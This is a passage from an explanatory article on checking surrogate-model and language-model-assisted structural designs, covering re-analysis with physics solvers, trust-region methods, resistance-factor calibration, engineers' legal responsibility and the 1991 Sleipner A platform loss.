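| Hand check of internal forces | Predicted forces and member strengths | A strength that the members cannot provide | Bias in the solver behind the training data | The prediction is wrong for the assumed truss |
| Perturbation audit | Predictions for altered designs and a known trend | False dips and reversed trends | Errors that neighbouring designs share | At least one prediction is wrong |
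| Second model | Another model with error intervals | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make | Warning only |
| Distance detector | Training designs, and sometimes the search history | Designs unlike the training data | Errors close to the training data | Warning only |
| Conformal bound | Held-out designs with known results | Limits that ordinary surrogate errors could break | Larger errors at selected or unusual designs | Warning only |

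## What does re-analysis with a physics solver catch and miss?

Re-analysis means evaluating a proposed design again with the physics solver or the code equations instead of the surrogate. For the 382 mm timber beam, one calculation replaces the predicted sag of 19.9 mm with the true 21.6 mm and shows that the design fails. Re-analysis catches any surrogate error in a quantity that the solver computes, but not an error in the solver or a load or rule that the engineer left out.

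### From one re-analysis to a loop

Rejecting the 382 mm beam leaves the engineer without a design, so the usual procedure is a loop:

1. Search the surrogate for the best designs.
2. Re-analyse those designs with the solver.
3. Add the results to the training data and refit the surrogate.
4. Repeat until the returned design passes re-analysis and another round brings little improvement.

For the timber beam, one round of re-analysis and correction is enough. The solver's sag is 1/0.92 times the predicted sag. If the engineer scales every prediction by that factor, the next search returns a 393 mm deep beam, which sags 19.9 mm and passes. This works because the surrogate underestimates sag by the same proportion at every depth. Most surrogates have errors that vary between designs, so correcting the prediction for one design that looks better than it is may lead the optimiser to another.

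The re-analysis loop alone does not guarantee a good result. Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, warns that an improvement on the surrogate does not guarantee an improvement on the detailed model. *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) notes that the surrogate methods common in engineering typically offer no guarantee of convergence under reasonable assumptions. Trust-region methods provide one by limiting how far each search can move.

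### How trust-region methods set the step

A trust region is the neighbourhood of the current design in which the algorithm looks for the next one. Unlike the validity domains described earlier, it moves with the design and changes size after each re-analysis. The algorithm runs the solver on the proposed design and calculates

ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement

The ratio ρ is near 1 when the surrogate and the solver agree, and near 0 when the surrogate predicted poorly, typically because the region was too large, as *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) explains. If ρ is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm rejects the proposal, shrinks the region and searches again from the old design. If ρ is high, it accepts the proposal and may widen the region.

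Suppose an engineer starts with a 450 mm timber beam. The surrogate is a straight line with the correct sag and slope at the current depth. Each beam's score is its depth in millimetres, plus 20 for every millimetre of sag above the sag limit, and a lower score is better. The first search may change the depth by up to 80 mm. If the ratio is below 0.25, the engineer rejects the new depth and halves the maximum change. If it is above 0.75, the engineer doubles the maximum change.

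| Proposed change (mm) | Predicted sag (mm) | True sag (mm) | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 to 374 | 19.9 | 23.0 | 76 | 15 | 0.20 | reject |
| 450 to 410 | 16.8 | 17.5 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | accept |
| 410 to 391 | 19.9 | 20.2 | 19 | 16 | 0.83 | accept |
| 391 to 393 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.00 | accept |

The algorithm finds the shallowest feasible beam, in whole millimetres, after re-analysing four proposals. On the way it accepts the 391 mm beam, which is slightly infeasible. An engineer who stops a trust-region search early therefore has to check that the last design meets every constraint.

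### What the convergence results assume

*A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, by Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, presents a method that provably converges, from any starting design, to a stationary point or local optimum of the detailed problem. At a stationary point, no small change offers a first-order improvement, but the method may still miss a much better design, for example a much lighter bridge with a different number of piers.

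The proofs also require the surrogate to become accurate as the region shrinks. *A globally convergent method to accelerate topology optimization using on-the-fly model reduction* (2020) assumes a bound of the form

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ζΔ^ν

Here f is the solver's result, m the surrogate's prediction, Δ the size of the region and ζ a constant. If ν is 2, halving Δ divides the largest possible error by four but the available improvement only by about two, so the ratio ρ approaches 1 as the region shrinks. The surrogate that underestimates sag by 8% does not satisfy this bound, because its error at the current design remains however small the region is. The engineer first has to correct the surrogate so that it matches the solver at that design.

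In *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025), Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues define the trust region by an error bound instead of a distance. The bound is the product of a number that grows with distance from the simulated designs, much like the standard deviation in Kriging, and a number that measures how strongly the true function varies. Because the second number usually can't be calculated, their experiments use the surrogate's value, which never exceeds the true one. The bound used in practice may therefore be too small.

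Proofs of this kind also require the problem to be smooth. *Convergence of trust-region methods based on probabilistic models* (2013) assumes that neither the function nor its slope changes abruptly between neighbouring designs. Restricting a design to stock sizes breaks this assumption, and a finite element mesh can break it too.

### Re-analysing a power module

The power-module study, *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, followed the loop for three rounds. A power module switches large currents, for example in an electric car, using chips soldered onto layers of copper and ceramic. The study varied three layer thicknesses and the type of ceramic, aiming to reduce warping, stress in the ceramic and strain in the solder.

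One simulation took about 2.9 hours. The surrogates were trained on 48 simulated designs and tested on 12 others. The test R² was 0.99 for warping but only about 0.31 for ceramic stress, so there was already reason to distrust the stress predictions.

Two optimisers, called A and B here, produced most of the designs for re-analysis. The table shows how far the predicted ceramic stress was from the solver's value, with a minus sign where the prediction was too low.

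| Chosen for | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best compromise, optimiser A | −16.5% | −1.2% | not checked |
| Best compromise, optimiser B | −13.4% | +2.5% | not checked |
| Lowest ceramic stress, optimiser A | −26.3% | −10.3% | −9.8% |
| Lowest ceramic stress, optimiser B | −26.0% | −10.4% | −9.6% |

In the first round, the surrogate's stress predictions for the lowest-stress designs were about a quarter too low. Adding the 13 re-analysed designs to the training data more than halved this error. The average stress error on four designs outside the training data also fell, from 14.0% to 6.7%. A third round changed little.

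The surrogate's predictions improved over successive rounds, but the search never found a design with lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60, at 10.55 MPa. In the first round, the surrogate predicted about 9.6 MPa for the lowest-stress designs, but re-analysis gave about 13 MPa, and no later round got below 12.86 MPa. The surrogate was accurate for warping, and there the search found a design that warped 4.8% less than the best of the original 60.

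Some of the remaining error may come from the solver's mesh. Rerunning four of the original designs with 61,000 elements instead of about 23,000 changed warping by at most 0.03%, but it changed the ceramic stress by −15.9%, −1.9%, −2.0% and +15.1%. The stress measure averages the values at calculation points within 0.1 mm of the ceramic's surface. These points lie in layers, so a new mesh or a different ceramic thickness can move a whole layer across the 0.1 mm cut-off. In one design, moving the cut-off from 0.09 to 0.10 mm lowered the average from 20.9 to 16.9 MPa.

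The computed stress can therefore jump for no physical reason as the ceramic gets thicker. An optimiser can exploit these jumps, as it does surrogate errors, by choosing designs whose mesh makes the stress look low. The study calls its ceramic-stress results indicative. Even with a more consistent definition of the average, the finer mesh shifted the stress by 7.5% to 10.3% in three of the four designs, which is about the size of the surrogate error that remained after refitting.

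### A physics engine as the only judge

Language models can now propose whole buildings. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes PE-Loop, a system in which a language model suggests changes to a concrete building and only a physics engine, a program that runs structural analyses, can accept the result. PE-Loop has no numerical surrogate, but as in surrogate-based design, a learned model proposes designs and a solver checks them.

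The user supplies a written brief, a sketch or photographs, and the site determines the building code and loads. For a given layout, PE-Loop searches 45 column widths, from 0.3 to 2.5 m. It tests the widest first, then repeatedly halves the range to find the narrowest that passes every static check. These checks include limits on sway between storeys, twisting and overall stiffness. If even the widest columns fail, the language model receives a list of the broken constraints and chooses one change, such as adding a concrete core or a shear wall. The loop runs at most 15 analyses per building and can report that it found no acceptable design.

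To test how much the engine matters, the team replaced it with a language model as judge. The judge saw the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but no results from the engine. Each version of the system made 180 attempts, three for each of 60 buildings.

| Judge | Designs accepted | Accepted designs that complied | Accepted designs that did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | 140 | 140 | 0% |
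| The language model that proposed the design | 89 | 37 | 58.43% |
| A stronger language model | 72 | 31 | 56.94% |

When the model that proposed the designs also judged them, more than half of the designs it accepted broke the code limits, and a stronger model did hardly better as judge. The engine's score was perfect by definition, because the engine also decided which designs complied. The comparison shows that the language models could not reliably tell from a building's dimensions whether it would pass. It does not show that they are poor at interpreting an analysis, because they were not given one.

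### Earthquakes, wind and deep beams

The engine's acceptance did not settle the matter either. Jiang and colleagues kept three further checks out of the loop.

For the earthquake check, the engine calculated how each building would move over time under a recorded ground motion scaled to the site, whereas the static checks use equivalent fixed forces. The wind check used three ten-minute series of gusts.

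The third check was a buildability rule from the Chinese codes that requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. PE-Loop tends to break this rule because it widens the columns before changing the layout, and its beams get deeper as the columns get wider. With columns 6 m apart and 1.5 m wide, the standard beam is 1.2 m deep and has a clear span of 4.5 m, only 3.75 times its depth.

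The team then built this rule into the loop. Before each analysis, the program reduces the beam depth as far as the rule requires, to 1.125 m in this example, and caps the column width. The table gives the results for 130 buildings, each attempted three times with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A design that failed the static checks counts as failing the other checks.

| Check passed | Rule not enforced | Rule enforced |
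|---|---|---|
| Static code checks | 91.3% | 61.5% |
| Earthquake time history | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| Wind time history | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Buildability rule | 46.4% | 61.5% |
| All four | 35.6% | 45.4% |

Without the rule, a third of the designs that passed the static checks failed the earthquake check, and nearly a quarter failed the wind check. One likely reason is that PE-Loop looks for the narrowest columns that pass, which leaves little margin for other loads. A separate test on 59 easier buildings fits this explanation. Only 19% to 31% of designs from a search without a language model passed the wind check, compared with 72% of designs from PE-Loop, which used 5.7% more concrete.

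A building that fails the earthquake check may still meet the code. The team ran the check on every building, even where the code does not require a time-history analysis. They also used only one ground motion per building, whereas codes usually call for several.

Enforcing the rule lowered the static pass rate by 30 percentage points, because many buildings had passed only with beams that were too deep for their span. But the share that passed all four checks rose by 10 points, and average concrete use fell by 10%. Of the designs the engine accepted, 74% now passed all four checks, up from 39%. The team tested this change with only one language model.

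In the test on 59 buildings, reducing the beam depth afterwards would have fixed 123 of 126 violations of the rule. But shallower beams make a building more flexible, so each corrected design would need another analysis. The fall in the static pass rate suggests that many would fail.

PE-Loop's results varied less with the choice of language model than those of four general-purpose coding agents, which could run the same engine but decided for themselves when to stop. Across four language models, PE-Loop passed the static checks in 77% to 91% of attempts, while the agent Codex ranged from 14% to 83%. Some agents often ran out of time, so poor judgement doesn't explain all of the variation. PE-Loop had the highest rate of passing all four checks with three of the four language models, but that rate never exceeded 36% without the buildability rule.

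The 130 buildings were also harder than average, because each needed an extra core or wall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every system passed the static checks on at least 93% of the buildings that needed only different member sizes.

### Solver feedback in other design tasks

A smaller study, *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026), tested a feedback loop on 44 simple beams, trusses and frames. A language model proposed each structure, and the system returned a list of the limits it broke and by how much. Compliance with the limits rose from 56.8% without this feedback to 98.6% with it, and the structures used 5.8% less material.

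Six of the 440 runs with feedback still failed, all because of the frame's layout. The language model could change only the members' sizes and materials, so it could not fix this. After ten rounds, the system stopped and reported the remaining violations to the user.

The 98.6% comes from the same checks that guided the repairs. In *Vibe Building*, a static pass rate of 91% fell to 36% once the team added checks from outside the loop. Luo and colleagues did not run an equivalent test.

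Solver feedback can also correct overly cautious designs. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) asked language models to design metal parts with a safety factor between 2 and 5. With finite element feedback, 49 of 83 parts (59.0%) were in this range, compared with 6 of 27 (22.2%) without it. Without feedback, most of the parts outside the range were stronger than necessary.

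A design can also pass every validity check and still perform poorly. In *PHYSDESIGNBENCH*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 16 open-ended design tasks, mostly for chips that guide light. Agents could test their designs on a simulator a limited number of times before submitting a final design. Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, 70 of the 176 final designs (39.8%) were invalid or ineligible, for example because they broke a manufacturing rule or had a wrong connection.

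OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted eligible designs for all 16 tasks. It had received error reports on 148 of its trial designs, so it evidently corrected many faults before submitting. But only two of its 16 designs came within 5% of every performance target. Doubling the time given to a weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, and raising its limit from 40 to 60 trials increased its eligible designs only from three to six. Chips are very different from buildings, so these rates are a poor guide to structural design, but they do show that eligibility and performance need separate checks.

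### Missing loads and rules

A solver analyses only the loads it receives. Jiang and colleagues' static checks take the worst value from separate gravity, wind and earthquake cases, without the factors that codes use to combine loads. That value can be too low when loads act together, although the team describes it as a conservative upper bound. If gravity puts 1,000 kN on a column and wind adds 400 kN, the column carries 1,400 kN, but the worse separate case gives only 1,000 kN. The omission matters less for sway, because gravity usually contributes little to it.

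Re-analysis can also miss a failure when the rule that would detect it is missing. The 12.5 mm timber plank from the earlier example passes re-analysis unless the engineer also requests a buckling analysis. The exact rule equations in the ship-hold study by Bagazinski and colleagues could not reveal buckling either.

The static limits that Jiang and colleagues list concern whole-building behaviour, and none compares the force in a beam or column with that member's strength. They left out the code's limit on column compression because their software does not report forces in individual members. Their "all four" pass rate also covers only one buildability rule, and they state that their certificate does not establish that a building is safe.

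### Errors shared by the loop and its check

Suppose the 8% error in the timber beam's sag comes from a coarse finite element mesh, not from the surrogate. Re-analysis with the same mesh repeats the error and again gives a sag of 19.9 mm for the 382 mm beam. The predicted and computed improvements agree, so the trust-region ratio is 1 and the loop settles on a beam that fails. A coarse mesh also contributed to the loss of the Sleipner A offshore platform in 1991.

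Repeating the analysis on a finer mesh can expose this kind of error, but checking one design may not be enough. The results for two of the four power-module designs changed by only about 2%, so an engineer who tested just those two would have missed the changes of around 15% in the others.

A check with new loads can still use the same model of the building as the loop. Jiang and colleagues' earthquake and wind checks use the same elastic model as the static ones, so they cannot reveal a mistake in it. In one of the team's own illustrations, the software mistakenly turned a building based on Hilversum's town hall into four unconnected pieces, and the earthquake analysis still ran, with each piece moving separately.

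Luo and colleagues check each model before analysis, but their connectivity test only requires the model to contain at least one node, so a building in four disconnected pieces would pass. They also show the user a preview, which might reveal the gaps. They tested the solver on ten standard cases, and its results agreed with textbook formulas and a second finite element program to within 3%. This is good evidence that the solver works on structures of those types, but it cannot show that a particular model represents the intended building.

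Only measurements can reveal an error that every simulation shares. In the power-module study, re-analysis confirmed the surrogate's warping predictions to within about 1%. But the solver predicted 287 µm of warping for a module, about 15% less than the measured 339 µm. A commercial program in an earlier study of the same module had predicted 329 µm, so comparing the two programs would have indicated a problem even without a measurement.

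## What does this mean for building codes and engineers' responsibility?

Building codes accounted for model error long before machine learning, because their equations also predict strength imperfectly. The codes multiply the predicted strength by a resistance factor, and engineers can calculate such a factor for a surrogate too. But that factor may be too high for a design that an optimiser has chosen, and an engineer is still responsible for the result.

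### How scatter sets the resistance factor

In North American codes, a structural part is strong enough if

φRₙ ≥ ΣγᵢQᵢ

Rₙ is the predicted strength and φ is the resistance factor. Each Qᵢ is the effect of one kind of load, such as self-weight or wind, and γᵢ is its load factor, which is usually above 1.

Jollymore, Tousignant and Packer (2025), in *Review and Evaluation of the Separation Factor Approach for Structural Reliability*, trace a widely used formula for φ to the early 1970s. Its derivation treats the true strength R and the total load effect Q as random, with normally distributed logarithms. If neither varies too much, the reliability index is approximately

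β = ln(Rₘ/Qₘ) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

Here Rₘ and Qₘ are averages, and V_R and V_Q are the scatter of each quantity (its standard deviation divided by its average). For a target β, the average strength therefore has to be at least

Rₘ = Qₘ exp(β√(V_R² + V_Q²))

The square root mixes the scatter in strength with the scatter in load, so a code committee could not set φ without knowing the loads. To separate them, the method replaces √(V_R² + V_Q²) with α(V_R + V_Q), where α is a constant called the separation factor. A value of 0.75 is accurate to within 6% if neither scatter is more than three times the other. The strength side then gives

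φ = δ exp(−αβV_R)

where δ is the average ratio of true to predicted strength. For an unbiased model (δ = 1) with α = 0.75 and β = 3.5, the results are:

| Scatter in strength | Resistance factor φ | Predicted strength needed to carry a factored load of 100 kN |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 114 kN |
| 10% | 0.77 | 130 kN |
| 20% | 0.59 | 169 kN |
| 30% | 0.46 | 220 kN |

If the safety margin is normally distributed, a reliability index of 3.5 means a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300. Jollymore and colleagues call such probabilities notional because nobody knows the true distributions well enough. They say the probabilities are useful mainly for comparing designs.

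The formula is disputed. Engineers traditionally set α to 0.55, but Jollymore and colleagues recommend 0.70 for steel parts when β is 3.5, which would raise the factor for 20% scatter from 0.59 to 0.61. The commentary to ASCE 7, the main US standard for loads on buildings, uses the formula with an α of about 0.7. A Canadian standard, CSA S408-11, says not to use the formula for resistance factors. The formula is good enough to show how scatter affects the margin, but a committee setting a factor should use a fuller calculation.

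### Where a surrogate's error enters

Prediction error is only one source of scatter in strength. Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, combines three sources:

V_R² = V_P² + V_M² + V_F²

V_P is the scatter in the ratio of tested to predicted strength, V_M is the scatter in the material, and V_F is the scatter in the dimensions. For simply supported steel beams, Galambos gives 6%, 10% and 5% respectively, which combine to about 13%. The average beam was 7% stronger than its nominal strength. With a target β of 3.0 and α = 0.55, the formula gives a factor of 0.86, close to the 0.85 then proposed for beams.

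If a surrogate with a V_P of 20% replaces the beam equation and everything else stays the same, the total scatter rises to 23% and the factor falls to 0.73. The engineer then needs about 18% more predicted strength to carry the same load.

V_P has to come from physical tests. If the surrogate learned from a solver, its score on held-out simulations measures only how closely it matches that solver. If the surrogate typically differs from the solver by 10%, the solver typically differs from tests by 10%, and the two errors are independent, the surrogate's V_P is about 14%.

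### A model with an R² of 0.933 and a factor below one half

In *Phys-MAIN*, Wakjira and Goshu (2026) calibrated resistance factors for a learned model that predicts the shear strength of beams made of ultra-high-performance concrete, a very strong concrete that usually contains short steel fibres. They used data from 510 laboratory tests. Existing codes do not adequately cover shear in this material.

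The model contains four submodels, for beams with fibres only, fibres and stirrups (steel links that resist shear), fibres and prestress, and no fibres. It predicts the logarithm of the shear strength V as

log V = Σᵣ wᵣ(x) [Σᵢ fᵣᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ hᵣᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + bᵣ]

Each f is a curve showing the effect of one variable, each h shows the joint effect of two, b is a constant, and w is the weight of submodel r for the given beam. An engineer can plot every curve and see what the model has learned. The curves are monotone by construction wherever mechanics determines the direction of an effect.

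Monotone curves do not guarantee a monotone total if the weights also change with a variable. Wakjira and Goshu therefore also tested the finished model by raising each restricted variable by 10% for every beam, and the predicted strength never fell.

The model's R² was 0.933 on beams left out of training. But to meet a target reliability index (β) of 3.5 within the framework of ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, engineers would have to multiply the model's predicted strength by a resistance factor of 0.485 for beams with fibres only and 0.625 for beams with fibres and prestress.

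In the simple formula, with no bias and α = 0.75, factors of 0.485 and 0.625 correspond to scatter of 28% and 18%. These are rough equivalents, because the study's calibration may use a bias and different load statistics.

The R² is high despite this scatter because laboratory beams range from small to very large. If the natural logarithms of their strengths have a standard deviation of 1, a beam one standard deviation above the middle is 2.7 times as strong as one in the middle. An R² of 0.933 on those logarithms then means a typical error of √(1 − 0.933), or about 26%.

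The low factors do not necessarily make the model worse than a code equation. ACI 318 normally uses a factor of 0.75 for shear, but its shear equations tend to underestimate strength. If an equation predicts 70% of the true strength on average, a factor of 0.75 lets the engineer use about 53% of the true strength, which is between the shares that Phys-MAIN allows.

Because of the spread between the configurations, a single factor of 0.55 for all the beams would not be conservative enough for those with fibres only, and an optimiser would tend to choose the fibre-only beams for that reason.

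### Why the factor may not protect an optimised design

A resistance factor is calibrated on the errors a model makes for ordinary specimens. An optimiser looks for designs whose strength the model overestimates.

Suppose an optimiser compares ten types of beam that actually need the same weight of material to carry a given load. It makes each one just heavy enough to pass with the resistance factor applied, then picks the lightest. The lightest is the type whose strength the model overestimates most, so the chosen beam is too weak if any of the ten is. If each has a 1 in 4,300 chance of being too weak and the errors are independent, the chosen beam has about a 1 in 430 chance, which lowers the reliability index from 3.5 to 2.8. With 1,000 types of beam, the chance would be 21%.

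This example assumes that only model error can make a beam too weak. In practice, part of the margin covers weak material, poor workmanship and heavy loads, and the optimiser's choice makes none of these worse. Similar designs also tend to share errors, which weakens the effect. The real loss of reliability is probably smaller, but it is hard to know by how much without testing.

A calibration can also fail because the chosen design is unlike the specimens. Researchers decided which 510 beams to cast, and an optimiser may select a combination of web thickness, prestress and fibre content that none of those beams had. An optimiser also removes the extra strength that ordinary buildings have beyond what codes require, for example because a contractor uses one beam size across a whole floor.

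Applying a margin during the search can help. A more direct remedy, as with conformal prediction, is to calibrate on designs the optimiser returns. For a resistance factor, this means building and testing some of those designs.

Optimisers can exploit errors in code equations in the same way. An equation with a few terms usually has smoother errors than a large neural network, so it creates fewer false minima, but it may still overestimate strength for a whole class of designs.

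### What the codes allow

An engineer who uses a surrogate only to search, and then checks the chosen design with the code's own equations, needs no special permission. The question arises if the surrogate's prediction is itself the proof of strength. Three major codes have routes for methods they do not contain:

- **EN 1990**, the European standard on the basis of structural design, permits design assisted by testing. An annex explains how to compare a strength model with test results, estimate its average bias and scatter, and derive a design strength. If the scatter is too large, the engineer may improve the model or divide the tests into groups, much as Phys-MAIN treats its four configurations separately.
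- **ACI 318** allows the sponsor of a design method outside the code to present evidence, such as analysis or tests, to the building official or a board of examiners.
- **ASCE 7** has a performance-based procedure, in which the engineer uses analysis, if necessary with tests, to show that the structure is about as reliable as the standard requires. The work needs documentation and independent peer review. For ordinary buildings, the target index is 3.0 if a failure would be gradual and local, and 4.0 if it would be sudden and spread widely.

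These routes depend on evidence of strength and reliability, so a learned model could in principle use them. The evidence would have to include tests that the model did not train on, because a flexible model can fit its training tests almost perfectly. Using only those tests would make its scatter look far too small and its resistance factor far too high.

### Could a learned model replace a code equation?

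The case for allowing learned models in building codes starts with the fact that many code equations are themselves curves fitted to tests. If a learned model has less scatter, the formula for φ gives a higher factor, whatever the model's form.

*A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) trained a network on experiments to predict the buckling load of thin conical shells. Small dents can greatly reduce this load, so engineers scale down the theoretical value by a knockdown factor. The network's inputs included a theoretical estimate of the buckling load, and its training penalised predictions above the theoretical elastic load. At the target reliability, the resulting knockdown factors were consistently higher than those in codes and earlier literature, so designers could use thinner shells. However, the penalty is a soft constraint, so the network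 could still overestimate the strength of an optimised shell.

The main objection is that engineers cannot easily see why a network gives a particular answer. Málaga-Chuquitaype expects software to take over conventional structural design, but acknowledges that machine learning can be opaque, with unexpected results and biases that are hard to detect. *Domain-Informed Genetic Superposition Programming* (2025) treats code compliance and transparency as non-negotiable in civil engineering. The study used a method that learns an explicit formula instead of a network, and applied it to the shear strength of 213 concrete beams with steel fibres and no stirrups. A building code could include such a formula, and engineers could work through it by hand.

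Other engineers can see which effects a readable equation includes and compare each with theory. A printed equation also gives everyone the same answer, whereas a network can change each time somebody retrains it, as Cieślak and Czyżewski's lattice networks did. But a readable equation can also be badly wrong, as the shear rule behind the Sleipner A platform was.

Neither side's arguments rule out using a learned model in a building code. A committee could approve one fixed version for one type of member, publish it with its validity domain, and set its resistance factor from independent tests that include optimised designs. Approving a general-purpose model that its supplier keeps updating would be much harder to justify, because the calibration would apply only to the version tested.

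Some engineers want to revisit safety margins. In *The future of structural design*, a book from the Institution of Structural Engineers, Norman et al. (2025) challenge common assumptions about these margins and over-design, but keep codes, judgement and responsibility as the basis of public safety.

### Who answers for the design?

Professional bodies agree that a person is responsible for the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that "AI cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer.

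Traviss (2026), in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, reported that CIBSE, the British body for engineers who design heating, ventilation and other building services, published a position statement on AI in November 2026. The statement supports innovation but stresses professional accountability, human judgement and building safety. Research for American engineering firms reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. According to HPAC's *ACEC Research*, the central finding was that AI does not reduce an engineer's professional responsibility and requires better judgement and governance.

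In the United States, the law normally requires professional engineers to sign and seal the documents for which they are in responsible charge, according to a separate ASCE policy on licensing (ASCE, 2024). An engineer at the public agency normally reviews these documents, but some jurisdictions exempt these reviewers from holding a licence. The reviewer may therefore be less qualified than the designer to question a surrogate model's results.

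In England, the building regulations require designers to be competent and to take reasonable steps to ensure that a building made to their design would comply. The Building Safety Act 2022 introduced a separate regulator for higher-risk buildings, such as blocks of flats at least 18 m high. The regulator must approve the design of these buildings before construction starts.

These duties all still apply when software makes a wrong prediction. Claire Hookham, an academic at the University of the Built Environment, told RICS, the professional body for surveyors, that courts are unlikely to accept "the AI made the mistake" as a sufficient defence. Her comment is an opinion about surveying work, not a court ruling on a structure, but the same reasoning would apply to an engineer who signs a drawing.

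The responsibilities of the people who build the model are less clear. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) believes that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Such a rule would make sense for surrogates, because an engineer who buys a trained model can test its predictions but may have no way to find out that its training simulations used too coarse a mesh.

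Signing is also of little use if the engineer cannot judge the result. An engineer who has never sized a beam by hand may not notice that a 12.5 mm plank would buckle. Structure magazine's *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* points out that young engineers have traditionally developed judgement through experience across projects, exposure to consequences and responsibility over time. It questions whether that can continue as firms automate more of the work.

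Independent checkers can catch what the designer misses, but only if they do not rely on the same model. EN 1990 recommends checking by a separate organisation for structures whose failure would have severe consequences. For a surrogate-based design, the checker should also use different software and work out the loads and the list of required checks afresh, because otherwise a rule missing from the designer's calculation will also be missing from the checker's.

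Regulators have to enforce these duties. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *'There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes'* reports a September 2026 lecture by Judith Hackitt, who led the official review of building regulations after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London. The review found that the rules were highly prescriptive but had little or no enforcement, and that people in the industry had known others were cutting corners. A rule that engineers must re-analyse every surrogate-based design would do little good if nobody asked to see the re-analysis.

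### The loss of the Sleipner A platform

The loss of the Sleipner A gas platform is instructive for users of surrogate models, although it involved no machine learning. On 23 August 1991, a Norwegian contractor was lowering the platform's concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. A wall burst, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody died, but *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) put the total loss at about $700 million.

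The base was 110 m high and consisted of 24 hollow cells. The cells left small triangular gaps where they met, called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down. The walls between the tricells and the hollow cells had to resist the water pressure. Thicker walls would have been safer but could have made the base too heavy to float properly, so the designers worked with small margins.

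OGJ's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that an investigation team from Statoil, the platform's owner, considered 24 other possible causes before concluding that the tricell walls and the joints next to them were too weak. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, and in the area that failed, the computed shear forces were 53% of the correct values. The team also blamed poorly detailed reinforcement and the lack of a separate design for the joint.

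Collins and colleagues re-analysed the wall for the firm responsible for the design and found that the Norwegian code's shear rule had also greatly overestimated how much compression along the wall would help it resist shear. By that rule, the wall should have withstood the pressure of 120 m of water, but it failed at about 65 m. It needed to carry 70 m safely, or 105 m with a safety factor of 1.5.

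A rough calculation shows how the two errors combined. It assumes that the shear in the wall is proportional to the depth of water.

| Shear force used | Strength used | Depth at which the wall appears to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Actual | 65 m |
| Correct | Code rule | 120 m |
| 53% of correct | Actual | 123 m |
| 53% of correct | Code rule | 226 m |

Together, the two errors made the wall look about three and a half times as strong as it was, and either one alone would have made it appear to meet the 105 m requirement. Re-analysis with a better mesh would therefore not have saved the platform if the designers had kept the code's strength rule. Statoil's team likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

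According to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own inquiry, and full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed the causes. Ivar Holand (1997), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, also attributed the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the finite element analysis and one in the reinforcement. One lesson he drew is that commercial software should automatically warn users when its results may be wrong.

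### What the checks on Sleipner A missed

The design software checked several thousand places on the structure for several hundred load cases, and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it left the ends of the tricell walls off the list. A surrogate used to screen designs or load cases can fail in the same way, since engineers re-analyse only what it selects.

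Formal quality assurance did not find the errors either, and Statoil's team noted that there had been few independent evaluations of the computer results. A hand calculation could have exposed the wrong shear force. By symmetry, each end of an evenly loaded wall carries half the total load. Seawater 70 m deep exerts a pressure of about 700 kN/m², so a wall with an assumed clear span of 4 m has a shear force of

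700 × 4 / 2 = 1,400 kN per metre of height

at each end. A program that gave 53% of this, about 740 kN, would plainly be wrong. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for finite element users based on the accident, adds that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be.

Collins and colleagues recommend doing such hand calculations on every project, however sophisticated the software. The engineers of the replacement platform had to follow this advice because finding and fixing every flaw in the software would have taken too long. They designed the new base by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, and most of it was already built when the new computer results arrived.

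Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, disputes that the loss resulted from an error. Wackers read the companies' internal reports and interviewed engineers who had worked on the platform. Norwegian Contractors had already delivered eleven platforms of this type. According to Wackers, its engineers did the job as well as they could, optimising the design within rules that left room for judgement, and their work passed the usual quality checks. Investigators who start from a disaster tend to look for a mistake, and in this case the companies wanted a cause they could fix quickly. The legal dispute, settled out of court in 1997, also focused attention on the main contractor.

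Wackers's account helps to explain why nobody noticed the problem, but a calculated shear force of 53% of the correct value is an error even if everyone involved followed accepted practice. For surrogate users, both accounts support requiring at least one check that is independent of the model that guided the design, because a team can follow its procedures, optimise in good faith and still approve a wall that will burst.

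### One error in many buildings

The shear rule that gave the wrong result for Sleipner A had counterparts outside Norway. Collins and colleagues note that the American Concrete Institute's 1971 code had influenced it, and that the American provisions were still unchanged nine years after the accident. A flawed rule in a shared code can cause the same error in every structure it applies to, and so could a flawed surrogate model that many engineers use.

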